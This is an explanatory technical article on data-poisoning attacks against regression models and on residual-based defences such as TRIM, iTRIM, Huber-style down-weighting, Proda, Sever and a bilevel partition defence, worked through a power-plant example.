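# Cleaning poisoned regression data by residuals: how bilevel defences work and why several poison distributions can defeat them

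## What a defender of a regression model is up against

Regression predicts a number from other measurements, such as a drug dose from a patient's records or a power station's output from the weather. A regression model learns from past examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can tamper with the predictions. Security researchers call this data poisoning. One family of defences treats the samples that the model predicts badly as suspect and retrains the model without them. How well this works depends mostly on how much of the data is poisoned, how far the poison lies from the clean data, and whether it comes from one source or several.

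### The model and its residuals

The public dataset *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2014) is a convenient example. It holds 9,568 hourly records from a gas-and-steam power station, covering 2006 to 2011. Each record gives four sensor readings (air temperature, air pressure, humidity and the exhaust vacuum of the steam turbine) and the plant's electrical output, which ranges from 420.26 to 495.76 megawatts (MW).

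The four readings are the inputs, and the recorded output is the target, also called the label in many papers. The simplest model, a linear one, multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A sample's residual is its recorded target minus the model's prediction for it. If the model predicts 466 MW for an hour in which the plant delivered 470 MW, the residual is 4 MW.

Ordinary least squares picks the weights and the constant that minimise the average squared residual, called the squared loss. On fresh test data the same quantity, the mean squared error (MSE), measures how good the model is. The squaring matters a great deal for poisoning because one residual of 40 MW adds as much to the loss as a hundred residuals of 4 MW. A line that runs closer to a few extreme samples can therefore have a lower loss even if it fits most of the ordinary ones slightly worse.

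Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which steadies the fit when the inputs are numerous or overlap. With a single input, the general formula in Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, shrinks to

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{covariance of input and target}}{\text{variance of input} + \lambda}$$

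Suppose the plant delivers 485, 475, 465 and 455 MW at 5, 10, 15 and 20 °C. The variance of the temperatures is 31.25 and the covariance is −62.5, so least squares (λ = 0) gives a slope of −2 MW per degree, and λ = 1 gives −1.94. A larger λ gives a flatter line. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the data, which is one reason researchers usually rescale every column to run from 0 to 1 first.

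### Who can poison the data

An attacker can poison a regression model with little access to its training data. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, studied a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, whose 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. Adding 2% poisoned samples raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07 and cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the right one) by about a fifth. If a crawler collects the training data from the web, an attacker only has to post poisoned samples where it will find them.

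Researchers disagree about how much of a dataset one attacker can poison. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, noted that earlier work rarely considered a poisoned share above 20%, because an attacker in a crowdsourcing project controls only a few of the participants. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that much larger shares are realistic. Industrial sensors tend to come from a few suppliers, many devices have the same weakness, and compromising one more takes almost no extra effort. The second argument seems to fit a power plant better.

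What an attacker can do also depends on their access. Someone who can write to the plant's database can add invented hourly records without changing the true ones. Someone who controls only the power meter can change the output recorded for each hour but cannot add records. Other attackers can alter the inputs, or both the inputs and the target. Most research on poisoning regression models concerns attackers who want to make predictions worse in general, and it often assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the learning method.

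### Counting the poison

The poison ratio, written ε, is the poisoned share of the whole training set. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned samples to 400 clean ones, ε is 100/500, or 0.2. Some papers divide by the number of clean samples instead, and would give the same attack as 0.25. With n clean and p poisoned samples, and α for the ratio to the clean count,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{p}{n+p} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p}{n} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

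| Poisoned samples added to 400 clean ones | Share of the whole set (ε) | Ratio to the clean count (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3,600 | 0.9 | 9 |

The poisoning rate of a dataset with n clean and p poisoned samples, N in total, can be given as a share of the whole, p/N, or as a ratio to the clean count, α = p/n. The two are nearly equal at low rates, so they are easy to mix up. Jagielski and colleagues define both, though their formula for the share has n/N instead of p/N (the α/(1+α) next to it is right). Müller and colleagues write the rate as ε, but their version of the trimming defence TRIM keeps N/(1+ε) of N samples, which is correct only if ε is the ratio to the clean count. A defender with 400 clean and 100 poisoned samples who enters the share, 0.2, into that formula keeps 417 samples, at least 17 of them poisoned.

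An attacker who changes records instead of adding them leaves the total number unchanged. Altering 100 of 500 records also gives ε = 0.2, but the defender loses 100 clean samples as well.

A single bad reading spoils a record, so ε can rise quickly. If 1% of the entries in a table with 100 inputs and two targets are bad, at random, Centofanti and colleagues expect 64% of the records to contain at least one bad entry. For the power plant, with its five columns, the same 1% spoils about 5% of the records. They add that robust methods which judge whole records need at least half of them to be clean. Below that, the clean relation no longer dominates a competing one that the bad records generate.

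The same ratio of poison can come from one source or several. Each source, called a poison distribution, has its own relation between inputs and target. One might be a meter that reads 30 MW too high, and another a contractor who uploads invented summer records. Two poison distributions of 10% each may be quite a different problem for a defence than a single one of 20%.

### The attacks that researchers test with

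Tests of defences draw on a small stock of attacks:

- Optimised injection adds samples whose values the attacker tunes by computer, with the aim of making the trained model as wrong as possible on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues raised the MSE with it by a factor of up to 155.7.
- StatP, a statistical attack by the same researchers, adds samples drawn to resemble the training data overall and then pushed to extreme values. It aims for comparable damage at high speed and with little knowledge of the model. It works on linear models, but Müller and colleagues found that 10% of it moved a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055, because a flexible model can fit the extreme corners and the clean data at once.
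- Label flipping, which Müller and colleagues call Flip, pairs realistic inputs with a target at the far edge of the allowed range. The aim is to contradict the clean data where the clean data lie, so that flexible models suffer too. Adding 4% doubled the MSE of most models, on average over 26 datasets.
- The additive attack adds a constant to recorded labels so that the model predicts too high.
- Random label noise imitates faulty data acquisition, and needs no attacker at all.

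In *Model Residuals as Shields*, Lin, Roy and colleagues test a defence for smart grids against all of these except StatP. In their tests, optimised injection and flipping add samples, while the constant and the noise alter labels already in the set. The constant is 2, on labels that run from 0 to 1. For the power plant, that would add about 151 MW to outputs that span only 75.5 MW. A plain range check would catch this, so catching it is weak evidence that a defence works. Random noise, by contrast, changes some labels so little that they are hard to detect and do little harm if missed.

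### Bilevel problems

An attacker who wants the best possible poison cannot score a set of samples just by looking at it. The score is the error of the model that somebody later trains on it, so every candidate set calls for a new fit. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem: an optimisation problem whose outer choice gets its score from the solution of an inner one. Jagielski and colleagues write the attack as

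$$\max_{D_p} \; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, and D′ is a set of clean samples on which the attacker measures the damage W. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the model parameters θ* that minimise the loss L on the clean and poisoned samples together.

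A defender can use the same bilevel form. The outer problem chooses how to split the data into a kept set and an excluded set of suspected poison, and the inner problem fits the model to the kept set. The defender wants the model to be accurate on clean data, which is the opposite of the attacker's aim. The attacker can measure success on samples known to be clean, but the defender usually doesn't know which samples those are and has to use a substitute score made from residuals. The partition defence of Lin and colleagues, for instance, looks for the split with the largest average squared residual on the excluded set. Such a defence depends on how well its score tracks the model's accuracy on clean data.

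Neither attackers nor defenders can try every option. There are more than 10^107 ways to pick 100 samples out of 500, for example. In practice both improve a starting guess step by step, so they may end at an answer that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

### Why one round of outlier deletion fails

The simpler defence of fitting the model once, deleting the samples with the largest residuals and fitting again can fail, as the small power plant example shows. Suppose there are 100 clean records at each of the four temperatures, all exactly on the line that falls by 2 MW per degree. An attacker adds 100 records of 495 MW at 35 °C. Both values are within the plant's normal range, but the true line gives 425 MW at that temperature.

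| Temperature | Records | Recorded output | Residual from the true line | Residual after fitting all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | clean | 485 MW | 0 | +14.5 |
| 10 °C | clean | 475 MW | 0 | +2.6 |
| 15 °C | clean | 465 MW | 0 | −9.2 |
| 20 °C | clean | 455 MW | 0 | −21.1 |
| 35 °C | poisoned | 495 MW | +70 | +13.2 |

Least squares on all 500 records gives a slope of +0.38 MW per degree, but the true slope is −2. The poison has pulled the fitted line towards itself, so the clean records at 20 °C have the largest residuals. A defender who deletes the 100 records with the largest residuals deletes exactly those. The second fit has a slope of +0.53, which is further from the truth, and the poison's residual shrinks to about 5 MW.

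Statisticians call it masking when bad samples make one another look normal, and swamping when good samples look bad. Neither problem is new, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces warnings about masking back to a 1974 paper by the statistician Frank Hampel.

The usual refinement is to leave out one sample at a time, refit, and check how far that sample lies from the new line. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, explain that this breaks down when there are several outliers, because those that remain keep the fit from moving much, inflate the estimate of normal scatter, or both. In the power plant example, removing one poisoned record still leaves 99 at the same spot.

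Changing the loss helps only sometimes. Huber's loss, a standard remedy, is squared for small residuals and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of samples with large residuals. On the warfarin data with 2% flipped labels, Müller and colleagues found that the error of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. But Jagielski and colleagues found that against optimised injection it sometimes did worse than no defence. A likely reason is that the loss does little about samples with unusual inputs, which can pull the line towards themselves until their residuals are no longer large.

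Yiyuan She and Art Owen show the weakness on a well-known artificial dataset of 75 cases, ten of them true outliers. A method closely related to Huber's loss missed all ten and flagged four good cases instead, and no other tuning fixed this. A version that alternated between fitting the model and applying a hard cutoff to the residuals flagged exactly the ten outliers. Residuals can be informative if the defence keeps revising the fit and the list of suspected outliers together.

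### Scoring a defence

In a test, the researchers know which samples they poisoned, so they can score a defence by its precision, the share of excluded samples that are poisoned, and its recall, the share of poisoned samples that are excluded. If there are 100 poisoned samples and the defence excludes 95 of them along with 15 clean ones, its precision is 0.86 and its recall is 0.95. The single round of deletion at the power plant scores zero on both. Low precision wastes clean data, and low recall leaves poison in the kept set. Excluding samples at random gives a precision of about ε, the poisoned fraction of the data, so a precision of 0.8 is good when ε is 0.2 but about the same as chance when ε is 0.8.

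The defender ultimately wants a good model, so researchers also compare the defended model's MSE on clean test data with that of an oracle model, which is trained on exactly the clean samples, as if the defence had perfect precision and recall. The oracle still makes errors, because the data are noisy and the model is a simplification, but its error is the best result a defender can reasonably hope for. Outside a test, a defender normally cannot compute precision, recall or the oracle's error, since all three require knowing which samples are poisoned.

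## Setting up a defence that drops the largest residuals

A defender who can't tell which samples are clean can still look for a large group that a single model fits well. If most of the data are clean and follow one relation, that group should be mostly clean too. Trimming defences search for the model and the group at the same time.

### The trimmed problem

Suppose the training set has N samples and the defender believes that n of them are clean. Jagielski and colleagues write the problem as

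$$\min_{\theta,\, I} \; L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here I is the kept set, D^I is the data in it, θ denotes the model's parameters, and L is the training loss on those samples (including the penalty on the weights for ridge regression). Samples outside the kept set add nothing to the loss, however large their residuals. Statisticians call this a trimmed loss.

The defender starts with neither a model nor a set of samples to keep, but either is easy to find once the other is known. The best set to keep for a given model is the n samples with the smallest squared residuals, and an ordinary fit to a given set produces the best model for it.

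The idea is much older than research on poisoning. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), a survey, traces it to least trimmed squares, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. This method fits an ordinary least-squares model while ignoring a fixed fraction of the most extreme residuals. The survey also describes an exact version, in which a yes-or-no variable for each sample records whether it is left out. A solver can then find the true optimum, but the computation grows quickly with the number of samples. Jagielski and colleagues instead use a fast approximate method, and apply it to models with a penalty on the weights and to deliberate poison.

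### TRIM step by step

Their method, TRIM, works as follows:

1. Pick n of the N samples at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the residuals of all N samples under this model, and keep the n samples with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the model to the new kept set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops changing.

Unlike a single round of deletion, TRIM reconsiders every sample in every round, so a sample that it drops early can come back later.

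The loss can't rise from one round to the next. Step 3 swaps samples with larger residuals for samples with smaller ones, which lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Step 4 fits the best model to the new kept set, so its loss on that set can't be higher than the old model's. Since there are finitely many kept sets of size n and the loss falls in every round but the last, TRIM must stop. The number of rounds can't exceed the number of possible kept sets, which is very large, but Jagielski and colleagues needed a few dozen rounds at most. On their housing data, TRIM took 0.02 seconds on average.

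TRIM can still stop at the wrong answer, and it does so in the power plant example from the previous section, with 400 clean records and 100 poisoned ones at 35 °C. A random start of 400 records nearly always contains between 70 and 90 poisoned ones. TRIM therefore starts by dropping the clean records at 20 °C, as a single round of deletion does, and the refit gives these residuals:

| Temperature | Records | Residual after refitting (MW) | TRIM's next choice |
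|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | clean | +11.0 | keep |
| 10 °C | clean | −1.7 | keep |
| 15 °C | clean | −14.3 | keep |
| 20 °C | clean | −27.0 | exclude |
| 35 °C | poisoned | +5.1 | keep |

The 400 smallest residuals belong to the records that TRIM has just kept, so the kept set doesn't change and TRIM stops. The mean squared residual of this set is about 89. The correct set, all 400 clean records, would have a mean squared residual of zero, but TRIM can't reach that set by small improvements. Such a stopping point is called a local optimum.

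Running TRIM again from other random starts would hardly help here, because almost all of them contain about the same share of poison. A better starting model might help, and She and Owen start their own alternating method from a fit produced by another robust method. They say the best robust regression methods usually do the same.

### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage that poison can do. With their ratio converted to ε, it reads

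$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\; L(D_{tr}, \theta^*)$$

The right side contains the oracle model θ* and the clean data D_tr. The left side contains θ̂, the best possible solution of the trimmed problem, and D′, which is part of the clean data.

The proof is short. The set of all n clean samples is a permitted kept set, so the best solution can't have a higher loss than the oracle. At most p of the n samples the best solution keeps are poisoned, so at least n − p are clean. In the worst case those clean samples account for the entire loss, and averaging that loss over n − p samples instead of n gives the factor in the formula.

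| Poison ratio ε | Share of the clean data that the bound covers | Largest error on that share, relative to the oracle's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 1.13 times |
| 0.2 | 75% | 1.33 times |
| 0.3 | 57% | 1.75 times |
| 0.4 | 33% | 3 times |

The bound holds for any poison, but only for the best solution of the trimmed problem, which TRIM may not find. In the power plant example, the oracle's loss is zero, so the bound is zero too, yet TRIM's model has a mean squared residual of about 110 on the clean records it kept.

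The bound also doesn't limit the error on the clean samples outside D′, which are a quarter of the clean data at ε = 0.2. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data when there is little poison. That would be reasonable if D′ were a random part of the clean data, but TRIM excludes samples with large residuals, so the clean samples it leaves out are probably the ones the model predicts worst. For a power plant, they could be all the hours in one kind of weather.

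### The size of the kept set

TRIM needs n, the number of clean samples, as an input, so the defender has to know the poison ratio. In their tests, Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number of poisoned samples, which a real defender doesn't have, and the resulting MSE stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

Müller and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges the poisoning rate. They poisoned three datasets (warfarin doses, loans and house prices) with flipped labels at a rate of 0.04, then ran TRIM with guesses of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The error on clean test data was lowest when the guess was right. Lower guesses left poison in the kept set, while higher ones removed clean samples and, with them, some of the structure the model needed to learn. The researchers conclude that a defender should lean towards guessing too high, but a blind overestimate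 isn't good enough.

Greatly overestimating the amount of poison can be quite harmful. In *Integrating Data Cleaning and Robustification*, Bilgiç, Qian and Zeng (2026) developed a more elaborate trimming method and tested it on datasets that included one for predicting the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail. In one test they replaced 10% of the training samples with poison from the statistical attack StatP. The test MSE was 6.30 when the method kept the right number of samples. When it excluded a further 15% of the data, the MSE rose to 13.83, worse than the 9.97 of ordinary least squares with no defence. This is likely because a smaller kept set is easier to fill with a tight cluster of poison and whichever clean samples happen to agree with it. However, excluding the extra 15% improved the MSE from 9.88 to 7.18 for a variant of the method with a different kind of protection.

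### Estimating the poison ratio from the loss curve

iTRIM, a defence by Müller and colleagues, uses the training loss to choose the poison ratio. It runs TRIM at evenly spaced guesses from zero up to a chosen maximum and records the training loss each time. It picks the first guess whose loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold, then cleans the data with that guess. Ordinary model selection would choose the ratio with the lowest error on a separate validation set, but here that set would come from the same poisoned source.

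On the warfarin data with a poisoning rate of 0.04, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the guessed rate rose from zero to 0.04, and barely changed after that. The bend comes where TRIM has removed all the poison. Müller and colleagues tested both methods on 26 datasets, giving plain TRIM a fixed guess of 0.14 and iTRIM a maximum of 0.14. iTRIM had the lower test error throughout, especially when the true rate was far below 0.14. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTRIM brought the median error of the seven models back to 8.51, almost exactly its unpoisoned level. These results are all for poison with flipped labels, whose extreme targets make the bend unusually sharp.

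Two details of iTRIM need care:

- The published rule overshoots by one step. If the guesses are 0.02 apart and the true rate is 0.04, the first small change in the loss is the one from 0.04 to 0.06, so iTRIM picks 0.06. On unpoisoned data it would throw away one step's worth of clean samples. With six guesses up to 0.14, that is about 2.7% of the data.
- Müller and colleagues use a threshold of 0.001 and report that anything from 0.0001 to 0.05 works about as well. The top of that range looks too loose. With targets scaled to run from 0 to 1, a squared residual is rarely above 1, so removing 2.7% of the samples can hardly change the mean loss by more than about 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would accept the first step almost regardless of the poison.

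Bilgiç and colleagues look for the bend without a threshold. They use the sum of the absolute residuals as the loss. Starting with half of the samples, they enlarge the kept set one sample at a time, solve the trimmed problem at each size, and record how much the loss rises. For each possible break, they fit one straight line to the increases before it and another to those after it. They take the break with the best overall fit as their estimate of the number of clean samples.

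Adding an outlier to the kept set should raise the loss more than adding a clean sample. While some clean samples are still outside the set, the next sample added is clean. Its residual is ordinary noise, and the model barely changes because it already follows the clean relation. Once all the clean samples are in the set, the next sample must be an outlier. It adds a larger residual and may also pull the model away from the clean samples, which raises their residuals.

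Bilgiç and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the loss rises when one more sample is kept. Let L(l) be the lowest loss with l samples kept. Then L(l+1) − L(l) is at least the largest residual in the best set of l+1 samples, because dropping the sample with that residual leaves l samples, whose loss can't be below L(l). If that sample is an outlier, they assume its residual is at least its typical distance from the true relation. This assumption fails under masking, because the poison's residuals are then small.

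A clear bend in the loss doesn't prove that a defence has excluded the right samples. In the power plant example, the loss with exact solutions stays at zero up to 400 kept records and then jumps by 70 MW with the first poisoned one. With TRIM-style alternation from a random start, it rises by about 14 MW per record just below 400 and by 28 MW per record above. The bend is still at 400, the right number, but the 100 excluded records are the clean ones at 20 °C.

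Noise also makes the bend harder to see. The trimmed problem adds samples with small residuals first, so the increases grow even when all the data are clean. With normally distributed noise, the residual is about 0.7 standard deviations at the halfway mark and about 2 at the 95% mark. Poison only two or three standard deviations from the clean relation would look much like the tail of the clean data.

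Solving the trimmed problem hundreds of times is slow on a large dataset. Bilgiç and colleagues suggest trying a coarse grid of sizes before a fine one, or estimating the ratio from a random sample small enough to solve exactly. They also allow approximate solutions, because the shape of the curve matters more than its exact values. Given the power plant example, exact solutions on a small sample seem safer.

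### Removing samples and protecting the fit

Even a perfectly cleaned kept set is only a finite, noisy sample of the conditions in which the model will be used. Distributionally robust optimisation accounts for this by choosing the model with the best worst-case performance over all datasets within a small distance of the one at hand. However, when used alone on poisoned data, it prepares the model for extreme samples, including the poison.

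Trimming instead ignores extreme samples. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (2024) calls trimming optimistic and protecting against the worst case pessimistic. It finds that removing outliers generally lowers bias (systematic error) and raises variance (how much the fitted model would change with a fresh sample of data). Protecting against the worst case generally lowers variance and, if the model has the right form, raises bias. Using both might therefore balance bias and variance.

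Bilgiç and colleagues combine them in one problem:

$$\min_{I,\,\beta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in I}\left|y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta\right| \;+\; \rho\,\lVert(-\beta,\,1)\rVert_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

The first term is the average absolute residual on the kept set, where x_i and y_i are a sample's inputs and target and β is the vector of model weights. The second term protects against shifts in the kept samples. The defender sets ρ, the average distance they might shift. If distance is Euclidean, the double bars give the length of the vector inside them. Moving a sample by a distance d can change its residual by at most d times this length, so the second term is the most that an average shift of ρ can add to the loss.

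The true power plant line has a slope of −2, so the length is √5, or about 2.24. An average shift of 0.5 (counting degrees and megawatts alike) could add up to 1.1 MW to the average residual. The same shift could add less for a flatter line, so the protection acts much like the penalty in ridge regression.

Removing outliers also allows a smaller ρ for the same level of confidence, because the kept samples lie closer to the clean distribution. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, study the same two problems theoretically for a family of models that includes linear regression with absolute residuals.

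In a test on artificial data, averaged over 50 runs, Bilgiç and colleagues kept 80% of the samples whenever a method removed any. The test MSEs were:

| Method | Outliers in the target only | Outliers in the inputs and the target |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.47 | 31.73 |
| Absolute residuals, no removal | 1.21 | 28.91 |
| Protection only | 1.05 | 29.02 |
| Removal only | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Removal and protection | 1.10 | 1.05 |

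When the outliers had ordinary inputs, protection alone did best. When the inputs were corrupted too, every method without removal failed badly, and adding protection to removal helped only slightly. Against an attacker who can invent whole records, removal therefore provides nearly all of the benefit.

A defender would probably get somewhat worse results than these, because Bilgiç and colleagues tuned ρ on separate validation data with outliers of the same kind, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't make such data. The results also depend on the solver. Their fast alternating method found the best solution of the combined problem in 45 of 50 runs when only the target had outliers, and in 37 of 50 when the inputs had them as well. For the variant with a different kind of protection, it found the best solution in none of the 50 runs with outliers in both. Adding a search through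 neighbouring solutions raised all of these counts to 50, so a trimming defence should probably include one.

### Down-weighting instead of excluding

Some defences keep every sample but limit the influence of the suspicious ones. ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, do this for a system that checks control commands in a power grid. They give each training sample its own correction δ, which can absorb an error in the recorded target, and solve

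$$\min_{\alpha,\,\delta}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\alpha\cdot x_i - p_i + \delta_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

Here α contains the model's weights and p_i is the recorded command. The term with λ penalises nonzero corrections, which makes the corrections sparse, meaning that most of them are exactly zero.

This yields exactly the same model as the Huber loss, although it looks like a way to find and repair poisoned samples. For a sample with residual r, if |r| ≤ λ, the best correction is zero and the sample adds ½r² to the objective, as in least squares. If |r| > λ, the best correction reduces the residual to size λ. The remaining residual then adds ½λ² and the correction adds λ(|r| − λ), for a total of λ|r| − ½λ². These two cases are the two pieces of the Huber loss. She and Owen had proved a slightly more general version in 2010, and credit earlier ones to Gannaz and Antoniadis.

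The equivalence means that the correction never removes a sample's influence. With λ = 5 MW, a sample with a residual of 40 MW still pulls on the line as hard as one with 5 MW, and a hundred poisoned samples at one spot pull a hundred times as hard as one. The Huber loss has a breakdown point of zero, as She and Owen note, so even a tiny share of bad samples can ruin the fit if the attacker also controls their inputs. In the power plant example, the true slope is −2. A very large λ gives ordinary least squares, with a slope of +0.38, and a λ close to zero gives the line with the smallest sum of absolute residuals, with a slope of +0.8.

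If the penalty for each correction is fixed, whatever its size, the defence excludes samples instead of down-weighting them. Enlarging a correction adds no further penalty, so the defence can absorb the whole residual, and the sample stops affecting the fit. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) compares the two kinds of penalty and finds that the fixed one gives less bias, more accurate estimates and smaller errors on new data.

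The advantage of down-weighting over exclusion is that its optimisation problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optima and the starting point doesn't matter. Ul Abdeen and colleagues also have a sensible way to choose λ, using a bilevel problem whose outer level scores each λ by how well the resulting model detects attacks among 200 expert-labelled samples. Their approach may be good enough against an attacker who can change only the recorded targets. If the attacker can also choose the inputs, exclusion is the better choice, provided that the defender chooses the starting point carefully.

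### Proda and Sever

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents Proda, a defence that replaces TRIM's one large random start with many small ones. Proda draws groups of γ samples, fits a model to each group, keeps the n samples closest to each model, refits, and returns the kept set with the lowest MSE. A group is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)^γ. With ε = 0.2 and groups of five, 29 groups reduce the chance of having no clean group to about 1 in 100,000. Proda would almost certainly solve the power plant example, because nearly any clean group of five gives the true line. But γ has to exceed the number of inputs, and groups of 50 would require about 800,000 draws. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on datasets with at most eight inputs, citing limits on computation. If the ratio is unknown, they suggest assuming 0.2, and argue that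 too high a guess mainly increases the running time. But it also shrinks the kept set, as in TRIM.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) looks at how each sample would change the model's parameters, instead of at its residual alone. It trains the model, computes each sample's gradient (the direction and strength of its effect on the parameters), and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the samples with the most extreme gradients in that direction and retrains, repeating this until the gradients no longer vary suspiciously. In linear regression, a gradient is proportional to the residual times the inputs, so a sample with extreme inputs can stand out even if its residual is modest. On a drug design dataset with 10% corruption, Sever had a test MSE of 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without corruption. However, the scale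 of the inputs can matter. In the first round of the power plant example, the poisoned records have the most extreme gradients if temperature is in degrees Celsius, but the clean records at 20 °C have the most extreme gradients if temperature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

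## Setting up a defence that splits the data in two

TRIM and similar defences need the poison ratio, or an estimate of it. The partition defence of Lin and colleagues needs neither. It looks for the split of the data for which a model fitted to the kept set predicts the excluded set worst. The reasoning is that poison can only harm a model if it conflicts with the clean data, so a model that fits one should predict the other badly. An open draft gives the formulas and settings, and a journal version appeared in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2025.

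### Scoring a split by its excluded samples

With I for the kept set and E for the excluded set, the problem is

$$\max_{I,\,E}\;\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\left(y_i-f_I(x_i)\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_I=\arg\min_f\;\sum_{i\in I}\left(y_i-f(x_i)\right)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

The penalty λ‖f‖² in the inner level discourages functions that fluctuate sharply.

Trimming defences also train on the kept set, but they choose it by how well the model fits it. This works only if the size of the kept set is fixed, because a model can fit a few samples perfectly. The partition defence's outer score depends only on the excluded set. The score is an average, so excluding a well-predicted sample lowers it, and in principle the optimisation can find the right size without being given it.

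Suppose 80 clean samples have target 0 and 20 poisoned samples have target 1. The model is a single intercept, so training sets it to the mean of the kept targets.

| Excluded set | Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the 20 poisoned samples | 0 | 1.00 |
| the 20 poisoned samples and 10 clean ones | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 of the poisoned samples | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Excluding too much and excluding too little both lower the score here.

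The idea comes from image classification. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the regression paper, looks for a split of a poisoned dataset such that a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. It sums the losses on the excluded samples instead of averaging them, and requires the kept set to contain at least 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the poison ratio (one half by default). A sum needs a minimum like this because it can favour a split just for excluding more samples. In the example above, the right split has a sum of 20, but keeping the poison and excluding all 80 clean samples has a sum of 80. The average is 1 in both cases, so averaging removes the advantage of a larger excluded set but leaves a tie.

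Bilevel cleaning methods more often score the outer level on a trusted set, a small set of samples known to be clean. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses a standard benchmark of 5,000 images of handwritten digits, with 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels corrupted. Its method learns a weight for each image and uses 100 clean images to judge the resulting model. Ul Abdeen and colleagues likewise score their outer level on expert-labelled samples. A trusted set lets a method identify the clean samples even if most of the data are poisoned. The partition defence has no trusted set at poison ratios below one half, so it needs another way to identify them.

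### From a yes-or-no split to a smooth one

The inner model is kernel ridge regression, which can follow curves as well as straight lines. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right)$$

The similarity k, called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. A prediction therefore depends mostly on training samples with similar inputs, and it shrinks to zero when the input is far from all of them.

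If every sample counts fully, the best coefficients are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of samples, I is the identity matrix and y contains the targets. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) multiplies λ by the number of samples in this formula because its loss is an average rather than a sum. The λ of 0.01 that Lin and colleagues use on about 10,000 samples would be about 0.000001 in that notation, so a value of λ taken from another paper may need converting.

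Since nobody can try every yes-or-no split, Lin and colleagues give each sample a real number w_i and convert it into a membership between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-Tw_i}}$$

A sample with a membership of 0.3 has a weight of 0.3 in training and 0.7 in the excluded set's score. The temperature T, a constant, sets how steeply the membership changes with w_i.

The inner problem still has an exact solution. With S for the diagonal matrix of memberships, the coefficients are (SK + λI)⁻¹Sy. Substituting them into the outer level gives a single formula for the score:

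$$H(w)=\frac{\sum_i (1-s_i)\,r_i^2}{\sum_i (1-s_i)},\qquad r=y-K(SK+\lambda I)^{-1}Sy$$

The two-level problem has become a one-level one, because the residuals r are now an explicit function of w. The defence can then climb H by gradient ascent, which means changing every w_i a little in the direction that raises the score and repeating. The gradient that Lin and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

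$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial w_i}=\frac{s'(w_i)}{\sum_j(1-s_j)}\left[\,H-r_i^2-2r_i\sum_j(1-s_j)M_{ji}\,r_j\right],\qquad M=K(SK+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The part H − r_i² is the direct effect of moving sample i towards the kept set. If its squared residual is below the current average, the average over the remaining excluded samples rises. The last term is the effect of refitting the model. Giving a sample more weight in training pulls the model towards it, which changes the residuals of all the others.

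The derivation in the draft's appendix gives s′ as s(1 − s), omitting a factor of T. The missing factor changes the length of the steps but not their direction.

### Avoiding the large matrix inversion

Every step of the ascent requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per sample. According to Wang, exact kernel ridge regression on N samples takes on the order of N³ operations and stores on the order of N² numbers in memory. For 10,000 samples, the matrix has 100 million entries.

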